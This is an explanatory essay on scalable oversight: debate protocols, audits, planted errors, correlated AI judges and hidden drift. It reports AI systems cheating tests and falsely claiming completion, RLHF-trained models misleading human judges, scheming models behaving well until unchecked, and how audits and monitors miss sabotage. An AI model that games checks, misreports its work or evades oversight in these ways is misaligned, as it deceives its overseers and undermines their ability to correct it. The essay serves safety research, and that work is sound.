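Their example is a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, then a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be overturned before the majority disappeared. So errors with a probability of 1/4 per favourable study could change the conclusion with certainty, and ρ is 4. A proof with 1,000 essential steps has a ρ of 1,000, because a 0.1% doubt about each step is enough to leave the whole proof in doubt.

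The value of ρ also affects how much training is needed. Ignoring constant factors, developers need about ρ^d debates before they get a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. Suppose every claim rests on three smaller ones, all of them true, and the debate goes down ten levels. If each claim needs all three, ρ is 3 and developers need about 59,000 debates. If any two of the three are enough, ρ is 1.5 and they need about 58.

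Alice must also be able to answer every smaller claim that could come up. If she can, and her argument is stable, the theorem guarantees her a minimum reward for telling the truth, whatever Bob does. If she lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low, even when her argument is unstable and full of claims that nobody can settle. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the original theorem, which defined stability differently.

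The theorem falls short of a working method in several ways. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists by constructing one from the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds one without them. The upper bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. The guarantee holds on average, so a judge could still reach the wrong verdict in an individual debate. The paper also contains no experiments with language models.

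Even with those problems solved, the method would reject some correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that it can't tell a true argument from a false one when both are unstable, so it rejects both. This is much safer, because developers see that the method has stalled when they might otherwise have accepted a convincing falsehood, but it still means the method can't extend checking to unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical claims, which are usually unstable, and keeping prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

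### Parts that still need judgement

All these methods of splitting a question depend on a person judging the smallest parts correctly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people will do so on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Their main example is a safety assessment for a new AI system, which they define as an estimate of the probability that the system isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own).

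One part of that assessment might be deciding how much an experiment shows about the new system. For example, researchers might have trained a small model to deceive them and shown that their test caught it. Experts could agree on every detail of the experiment and still disagree about whether the test would catch a much more capable model that had learned to deceive in another way. Splitting the question further may only produce more questions they could disagree about, such as whether the two models represent deception similarly.

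Splitting can still be useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. They list ways to improve the judgements, including carefully selecting and training judges and using the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions in several structured rounds. They expect such measures to fall short because human judgement has limits that better procedures can't remove.

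They also propose testing this on tasks that experts judge well and other people judge badly, by measuring how much each method raises the non-experts' accuracy. This would measure progress on some fuzzy tasks, though not on those where the experts are wrong as well.

### Evidence that fails together

A checker who judges every part correctly may still combine the judgements badly. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is scheming. It runs ten tests, each of which a scheming model would pass half as often as an honest one, and the new model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

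Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets a scheming model pass as easily as an honest one. After the same ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is about 17%. Another hundred tests of the same kind would leave that chance at about 17%, because they would share any such flaw. The company could have reported each result accurately and still been far too confident that the model was honest.

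These numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem with ten research papers that all assume one theory of how AI agents behave. They say such errors may be shared because AI agents have the same weights and training data, human reviewers have the same biases, or different projects use the same methods. The connections can also change suddenly, for instance if a new model learns to interfere with its own training, which would undermine every result that assumed it couldn't.

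AI reviewers of scientific papers tend to make the same criticisms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals, using assessments by 45 scientists. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Reviewers who agree may both be right, but the overlap suggests that a second AI reviewer adds less new information than a second person does.

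According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight methods don't handle this well. A typical debate treats the answer as a deduction from its parts, so a judge who accepts the parts accepts the answer. A safety assessment needs someone to work out how far the doubts about each part overlap. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can express some of this overlap, because he gives probabilities for combinations of answers as well as for single ones. But the upper bound on his computation grows so fast with the number of parts that the bound would be of little use for a hundred related studies taken together.

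One proposed remedy is to have fewer pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could periodically distil a large body of research into a few new studies. Developers would score these studies by how well a second agent could predict the original research's conclusions from them alone. People would then have much less to read and fewer overlaps to consider. However, a shared mistake in the original research would probably survive, because the score rewards reproducing its conclusions whether or not they are true.

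People who write safety cases for other technologies use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These could help with overlaps that somebody has noticed. Researchers could also have AI agents forecast groups of related events, then check whether the agents combined their estimates properly once the outcomes are known.

### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

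Sometimes running a decisive test could cause the harm that the checker wants to prevent. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between how directly a test measures the outcome and how safe the test is. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die if it doesn't. Testing the drug on cells in a dish harms nobody, but may reveal little about its effects on people.

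Many fuzzy tasks in business can be tested tolerably well. Nobody can say exactly what makes a good statement of company culture, but a company can adopt one and see what happens to its profits. Researchers who want a more capable AI system can similarly try an idea and see whether the system scores better. Griffin expects this sort of feedback to be available for much of this work, even if it is slow and expensive.

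The extension could stop at the question of whether a superintelligent system is safe to release. The stepwise procedure needs a sample of harder tasks whose right answers are known from some slower or more expensive method. The only method that answers this question directly is to release the system, which nobody should do as a test, because developers can't correct the training after a catastrophe.

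One reply is to proceed in stages, as medical researchers do. They test a drug on cells, then on animals, then on a few volunteers, then on thousands of patients, and stop if something goes wrong. AI developers can also begin with weaker systems, simulated environments and limited access. This works as long as each stage is a good guide to the next. Unlike a drug, however, a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

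Griffin doesn't claim that safe and fairly direct tests are impossible, but thinks a central question for the plan to automate alignment research is whether anyone can find such tests for it. If they exist only for the work of making AI systems more capable, that work could speed up while the work of making them safe falls behind.

### String theory and its judges

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith doubts that assistance can make up for a large gap in expertise. He imagines asking a huge team of ordinary workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to judge new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics. Other people split the job into small parts for them, and AI systems debate the relevant points. Carlsmith thinks the team would still be badly placed to judge the research, and that string theorists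 might be in the same position if an AI system produced string theory beyond human ability.

Nobody has tried this thought experiment in practice. In GPQA, outsiders with web access did far worse than specialists, which fits the intuition. But those outsiders had about half an hour per question and no trained AI assistant. A fair test would give people a good assistant and months to learn, though some of them would no longer be lay workers by the end.

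Carlsmith's own response is to aim first for an automated researcher that is only about as good as the best human experts, because judging work at that level should be much easier than judging superhuman work. Experts already judge one another's research, but they usually also have reason to believe that a colleague is honestly trying to get it right. They may lack that reassurance with an AI system, so they would have to rely more on the work itself.

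He therefore recommends evaluating both the work and how it was produced. Few people can check a string theory textbook line by line, but they can ask who wrote it and whether the authors have a good record. For an AI system, developers could study how its behaviour carries over from tasks that people can judge to tasks they can't, and inspect its internal workings for signs of honest reasoning. They could also train a system to imitate one trusted researcher so closely that people have grounds to trust it where they can't check its answers.

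This could help developers make progress where judging outputs had stalled. But good behaviour on checkable tasks would then have to predict good behaviour on uncheckable ones, which is the difficulty that small steps were meant to avoid. A scheming system could also behave well whenever it was being studied, making the evidence unreliable. For this reason, Carlsmith treats detecting and preventing scheming as an especially important part of evaluating the process.

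He worries most about conceptual research, such as inventing an approach to alignment that nobody can yet test. People judge such work mainly by thinking and arguing about it, and in fields like philosophy they have disagreed for a very long time.

### When checking is too slow

The amount of work people can check can keep growing but still be a shrinking share of the total. Suppose reviewers have 100 hours a week for 100 code changes, so each change gets an hour. With AI help, programmers start submitting 200 changes a week, but review time rises only to 130 hours. The reviewers can spend 39 minutes on each change, or keep spending an hour and let 70 more changes pile up every week. If a proper check takes an hour, shorter reviews mean that some changes can no longer be checked properly, even though the reviewers are as skilled as before.

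*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a longitudinal study of a company with a "2x mandate", a demand to double output. Such a company might watch its revert rate to judge whether quality is holding up. A revert undoes a change already in the product, often because it caused a fault.

A steady revert rate would be only weak reassurance. The rate includes only faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo, so it misses a security hole that nobody has exploited yet. Programmers may also fix a fault with a further change instead of reverting the original. And if the rate stays at 2% while the number of changes doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the number of reverts also doubles, from 20 to 40.

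AI systems can do more tasks than before, and longer ones. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks task length with a "time horizon", the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 estimates, estimates that the time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

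Growth of tenfold a year means doubling about every 110 days. If each step of the stepwise procedure doubled the length of work that people could check, developers would have to finish a step in under four months to keep up. In that time they would have to train the assistant, have specialists establish the right answers for a test sample, and retest the older tasks. If a step took a year, after two years the AI's tasks would be 100 times as long, while those that people could check would be four times as long. The comparison is rough, because a task that takes twice as long to do isn't necessarily twice as hard to check.

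The same pressure affects measurement of the systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR may measure a new model only some time after its release, or not at all, because its capacity is limited. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Scientific publishing has a similar backlog. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) writes that one author can now generate more plausible-looking papers in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. Reviewers used to treat clear and thorough writing as a sign of careful work, but that no longer helps. Kostakos wants them to mostly ignore the writing, and expects AI systems to eventually both write and review the papers.

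AI reviewers can keep up with the volume of submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI tried them for its 2026 meeting and surveyed authors and committee members. About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% didn't. However, 49% thought the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, while 14% disagreed. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of a paper. The survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show how many errors the AI found or missed.

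Faster review solves the problem of pace only if it also meets the required accuracy and catch rate. Otherwise developers have to hire and train more reviewers, or hold back work until someone has checked it. A stall of pace differs from an obstruction because holding work back is always possible in principle. But it takes time and money, and a company may find it hard to keep waiting if its competitors don't.

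## Could errors pass from step to step unnoticed, and how would anyone tell?

A stall wastes time and money, but developers can see it. If a company's fourth assistant helps reviewers no more than the third did, accuracy on the test sample of longer programs falls short of the standard, and the company stops there. Suppose instead that reviewers have begun to approve a kind of fault that neither they nor their assistant can recognise. If the specialists who wrote the answer key missed it too, the reviewers still score 95% on the test. The company trains the next assistant on the reviewers' verdicts and moves on to longer programs, where the same fault may be more common.

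Bowkis and colleagues draw this distinction for AI agents that do alignment research. The agents may fail to find a way to make the next system safe, and everyone may know it. Or their research may look convincing but contain critical errors that nobody has found, so developers confidently release an unsafe system. Both can happen without any agent wanting to deceive anyone. The second failure can be called "hidden drift", in which the process seems to advance while the judgements behind it get worse.

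A rising score doesn't rule out hidden drift. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated loop meant to improve a system using an AI judge's marks. The marks rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but only because the loop had settled on wording that the judge rewarded. A real improvement could have produced the same numbers.

### How errors get past reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect more undetected errors when AI agents do the research. One is that training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the share of errors caught can fall even when reviewers are as careful as before. On fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, this training could also make the remaining errors increasingly hard to spot.

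AI systems already misrepresent their work when a task is too hard for them. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues, who cite these figures from the companies' own publications, think many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but expect that to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

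AI agents also make mistakes that people rarely make. An agent might write a test for secret scheming and save it in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, it can detect that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer used to human work might not look for it. Models can also identify a text's author from very subtle clues, so information could leak in ways no reviewer would think to check.

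Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. When human researchers make different mistakes, their results conflict, which prompts someone to investigate. A thousand reports by copies of one model may all contain the same mistake, with no conflict to reveal it. The number of reports also puts reviewers under pressure to work quickly. Some correct solutions might rest on arguments that people can't follow, however much time they have.

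Errors can spread furthest when agents start to design the measures of success. If an agent proposes a flawed measure of honesty and reviewers accept it, every later project that tries to improve that score inherits the flaw.

Science usually recovers from such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on this kind of correction, because researchers might discover their mistake by releasing a dangerous system. Their paper makes this case by argument and doesn't estimate how often these errors occur.

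### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training a model to win human approval. The model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After training with a reward model based on general human preferences, the model was hardly more accurate, but people approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of errors people caught fell from about 53% to 30%.

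In a similar experiment with computer programs, the catch rate fell by 18 points. The trained model had learned to write programs that were wrong but passed the simple tests people tended to try. On the stories, it defended wrong answers by selecting or inventing evidence.

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code for the story experiment and found that the training software had cut the stories short (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts). By their estimate, 86–88% of the training examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, so the model couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward model hadn't seen the story at all, so it could only reward answers that sounded right. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward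 no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They tested only one of the three original set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges.

The original researchers replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that training software commonly cuts texts short. They had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The criticism still makes their result weak evidence about ordinary training. The result is more informative about what could happen beyond the boundary, where the judge also lacks something needed to tell right from wrong.

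Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same pattern with an AI judge. Small language models answered school mathematics questions, judged their own answers, and trained on those judgements. Zhou hid the correct answers from the judge and used them only for auditing. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, this inflation didn't occur.

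Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning at length. When a model could reason and started out 84% accurate, the gap between approval and accuracy was under nine points. With a model from another family, approval became inflated in three of five training runs. So hidden drift isn't inevitable, and it can grow most where a model is often wrong, as it probably would be on the hardest tasks in each new step.

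*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that when a model was rewarded only for changing a stubborn listener's beliefs, its invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

### Imperfect copies of imperfect copies

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a broader objection to Christiano's plan of amplifying a system and training a new one to imitate the result. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, but a real model would imitate the person imperfectly. Many copies of that model would then work together, and the next model would imitate the group, again imperfectly. Yudkowsky saw no reason to assume that a small initial imperfection would stay small through these steps.

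Yudkowsky thought a copy would probably still be safe if its only flaw was being slightly less clever than the original. But if developers know only that people can't tell the two apart, they have no assurance about differences people can't detect. His example was a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can test that it solves the puzzle, but it is much harder to show that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals.

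He also said that a group of well-meaning parts isn't necessarily well-meaning. Good people could each carry out one small step of a huge computation that none of them understood, and their good intentions wouldn't influence what the computation did.

Christiano agreed with much of this but replied that his plan didn't need perfect copies. In his view, the danger comes from training or searching that pushes towards the wrong goal, not from just any inaccuracy. He hoped to start with weak agents without that push, combine them in a way that added ability without introducing it, and repeat. The copies would make plenty of mistakes, but he wanted to design the process so that being less capable didn't make them turn against people.

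To detect a harmful push, Christiano wanted a more capable overseer that could see some of the trained system's inner workings, and methods for finding or ruling out rare but very bad behaviour. He considered both problems hard, and wrote that he would largely accept that the approach was doomed if someone convinced him that either was impossible.

Christiano's reply is about systems that pursue the wrong goal. He treated mistakes of competence as a separate problem that amplification would also have to solve. Both matter for checkability, because a wrong verdict becomes a wrong label whether the error was honest or deliberate. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for errors that people would miss however often they re-checked, and neither he nor Christiano had experiments showing how common such errors would be.

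### The point where checking ends

A system that pursues the wrong goal has a reason to behave well until nobody can check it. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike pointed out that a superhuman model would probably understand when its developers were taking the "leap of faith" of trusting it on tasks they couldn't evaluate. That would be a natural moment for a model with the wrong goal to start acting against them, and nobody could predict this from its excellent record up to then.

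Even with small steps, there is still a point at which the work becomes more than reviewers can check. If a company's reviewers can check programs of up to 800 lines and the company starts using an assistant on programs of 5,000 lines, the assistant may be able to tell which programs nobody will review properly.

Leike proposed checking a model's claims against each other in many ways to make lies harder to sustain. Suppose an assistant claims that a payment program is safe. Developers could ask separate copies of the assistant about the same function in different words, without letting the copies share information. They could have the assistant assess each part of the program separately and see whether the results fit its overall verdict. They could compare its claims with those of a copy trained by weak-to-strong generalization, with the assistant's own explanations and critiques, and with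 what researchers can learn about its internal processing. They could also check whether the probabilities it gives obey the rules of probability.

Each extra check makes it harder for a model to lie without getting caught. Leike concluded that a model that passed them all would be either truthful or an incredibly consistent liar, and developers would need enough checks that even their best models couldn't lie that consistently. They would have to keep adding checks, because each step in extending checkability produces a more capable assistant.

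This was a proposal, although researchers have tested parts of it, such as the consistency of forecasts. It is also meant to catch lies, and an assistant that sincerely misunderstands how banks settle payments could give the same wrong answer in every session and explain it coherently. Contradictions are therefore a good reason to stop the extension, but finding none isn't enough reason to continue.

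### Auditing a random sample

Developers could instead pick some approved outputs at random and have people check them far more thoroughly than usual. If 1% of the outputs are wrong, the chance that a random 300 include no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An audit of 300 that finds no errors therefore puts the error rate below about 1% at 95% confidence, which means that a process with a higher error rate would pass at most one time in twenty.

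| Outputs audited | Errors found | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

This suggests a simple stopping rule. Before each step, developers set the highest error rate they will accept, and they train the next assistant only if the audit indicates that the actual rate is lower. Requiring 300 outputs with no errors is strict, since a process with a true error rate of just 0.2% would fail about 45% of the time. Allowing up to two errors in about 630 outputs gives the same assurance, and the same process would fail only about 13% of the time. But if a specialist needs a week to check each output, 300 outputs would take one person about six years, and 630 would take more than twelve.

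The arithmetic assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they catch half, a clean audit of 300 shows only that the error rate is below 2%. Shi and colleagues measured a catch rate of about 21% among people who saw an AI's candidate answers. At that rate, the limit would be nearly 5%. If auditors never recognise a certain kind of error, the audit puts no limit on its rate.

Random audits also tend to miss rare disasters. If one output in 10,000 contains deliberate sabotage, 300 audits have about a 3% chance of including a sabotaged output. Random selection does help against a scheming system, because the system can't know in advance which outputs people will examine. But it doesn't help on tasks where no audit would be reliable, however long, and the system may be able to recognise these tasks.

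Zhou's use of hidden answers was an audit of this kind, and it revealed a failure that did not show in the judge's own scores. It took little effort because someone had already solved every question. Leike thought that developers without ready-made answers might manage extremely expensive evaluations in rare cases.

### Planting errors

An audit alone can't measure the auditors' catch rate, because nobody knows how many errors they missed. Developers can estimate it by planting known errors. If they hide 50 errors in a batch of programs and the auditors find 40, the auditors caught 80% of the planted errors.

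The catch rate for planted faults can help estimate how many real faults remain. Suppose the reviewers also found 60 real faults in the same batch. If they catch real faults at the same 80% rate, the batch originally had about 75, and 15 are left. But if real faults are harder to see and reviewers catch only 30% of them, there were about 200, and 140 are left. Training on approval makes the lower catch rate more likely, because it can make real faults harder to see without changing the planted ones.

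Developers shouldn't use reviewers' verdicts to train the next assistant if the reviewers' catch rate for planted errors is below a set minimum. Catching 14 planted errors out of 14 shows, at 95% confidence, that reviewers catch more than 80% of errors of that kind. To show that they catch more than 95%, they would have to catch 59 out of 59. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass applies only to the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

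People have run tests with planted flaws. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which four human teams investigated a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it was doing so. They found the model useful for evaluating auditing techniques and released a copy for others to study. However, a test with four teams and one model is too small to show how often people catch such flaws in general.

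Bowkis and colleagues propose, as future research, a test closer to the stepwise extension. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. The project would record which kinds of error go undetected and which review methods work best.

### Asking assistants of separate origin

A company could also have several assistants from different developers judge the same output. If their mistakes were independent, agreement would be strong evidence that the judgment was correct. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested for this independence with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

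Individual models were right about 68% of the time. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same habits would have been right about 94% of the time, but the real panel was right only 72%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges. People often disagree about sentences like these, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings, but that doesn't explain why all nine models departed from the majority human view on the same 51 sentences.

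Kohli summarises the overlap as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges at that correlation would not raise this number above about 2.6.

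More capable judges may overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each was right more than 90% of the time on one set of comparisons, but together they were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% of those three leading models, so a more varied panel isn't necessarily more accurate.

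Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that AI judges favour models that resemble them. In one example, a judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model above a larger model from another family, although the larger model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. This favouritism is a particular problem for a chain in which each assistant learns from the one before and may then be judged by it.

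*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

Panels of models seem to work better when each model solves the problem before seeing the answer under review. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) recommends this arrangement with models from different families, whose wrong answers tend to differ while their right answers match. The arrangement still can't remove errors that all the models share.

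Zhou's results show how much it can matter whether a judge writes its own answer before judging. After self-training, a panel of three model families that had to agree unanimously still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. A single judge accepted 71.9% even when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. When the training reward came from a judge that solved each question without seeing the candidate answer, that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which puts its false-approval rate below about 1%. But it could solve 93% of the questions itself. On programming problems, writing an answer first made the weakest judge slightly worse, because its own answers were mostly wrong. The method therefore helps least on tasks the judge can't do, which are the tasks that extending the checkable range is meant to help with.

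Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find the errors the judges share. Developers could repeat this at every step and stop relying on a panel once its shared errors exceed the limit. They could also hold back any output on which the assistants disagree, but agreement alone shouldn't be enough to move to the next step.

### Comparing old and new checkers

Neighbouring steps can be compared on tasks that both cover. Suppose the old team can reliably judge programs of up to 400 lines, and a new team with a new assistant is supposed to judge programs of up to 800. Both teams could judge the same 300-line and 400-line programs without seeing each other's verdicts. Where they disagreed, specialists would find out who was right.

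This would reveal any tasks the new team could no longer check, and any shift in its standards. It wouldn't show that the new team was accurate at 800 lines, where there is no reliable old verdict for comparison. The two teams may also agree on the same mistake if the new assistant learned to judge from the old team's verdicts.

Comparing only neighbouring steps can hide a gradual change. If each team disagrees with the one before it on 2% of programs, the tenth new team could disagree with the original on as many as 20%. Developers should therefore also keep a fixed set of programs that specialists judged at the start, show it to every new team, and leave it out of all training. They could set limits on disagreement with the previous team and on errors on the fixed set, and pause the extension if a team exceeded either.

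The human experiments described earlier didn't include such a comparison, but the fact-checkers who stopped benefiting from help once they had practice show why a single measurement isn't enough.

### Returning to earlier answers

If the extension works, programs that nobody could judge at step two should be checkable by step five. Developers could then check a random sample of those the company accepted at step two and see how many were right. Forecasts become checkable with time, so a company could compare its confidence in old forecasts with what happened, although it would need many of them.

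Lee and colleagues knew the correct answer to every sum, so they could look back in this way and see that old mistakes were getting worse while their model moved on to longer sums.

Reviewing earlier steps can only reveal errors late. If each step takes four months, a review at step five of the work from step two comes a year later, after the company has trained three more assistants on verdicts that may depend on that work. The company could act on the result only if it had kept the old outputs, the verdicts and a copy of each assistant. Under the stopping rule, the company would halt if the old error rate turned out higher than it had estimated at the time, return to the last step whose labels passed the review, and retrain from there. Retraining can't undo the effects of anything the company had already released.

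The new check must also improve on the old one in some way that doesn't depend on it. If the assistant used in step five learned from work containing step two's mistakes, it may confirm them.

### When every test shares a blind spot

Suppose 3% of approved programs contain a fault that none of the assistants can recognise and that people wouldn't notice without help. People using the latest assistant audit 300 programs and find no faults, so the company concludes that the error rate is below 1%. The company also plants errors to test its reviewers, but the assistant writes them, so they are all of familiar kinds and the reviewers catch them. Assistants from other companies, trained on much the same text, approve the same programs. Old and new teams agree, and a later review confirms the earlier verdicts. After these five tests, the company still hasn't found the fault, which is now in the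 next assistant's training data.

The company needs some evidence that doesn't pass through the assistants, since more tests of the same sort wouldn't help. It could run the programs on real payments with a limit on possible losses, ask for a formal proof of an important property, or have specialists judge a program before they see anything an AI system has written about it. These checks can miss faults too, but probably different ones, so they are more likely to catch a fault that the assistants taught people to accept.

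Such evidence may be too expensive to collect for more than a small sample, and it may not exist for some fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. A cautious developer would stop extending the range at the last step where the evidence did exist. If a developer carried on past that step, a clean audit would put an upper limit only on the rate of errors that its auditors could recognise.
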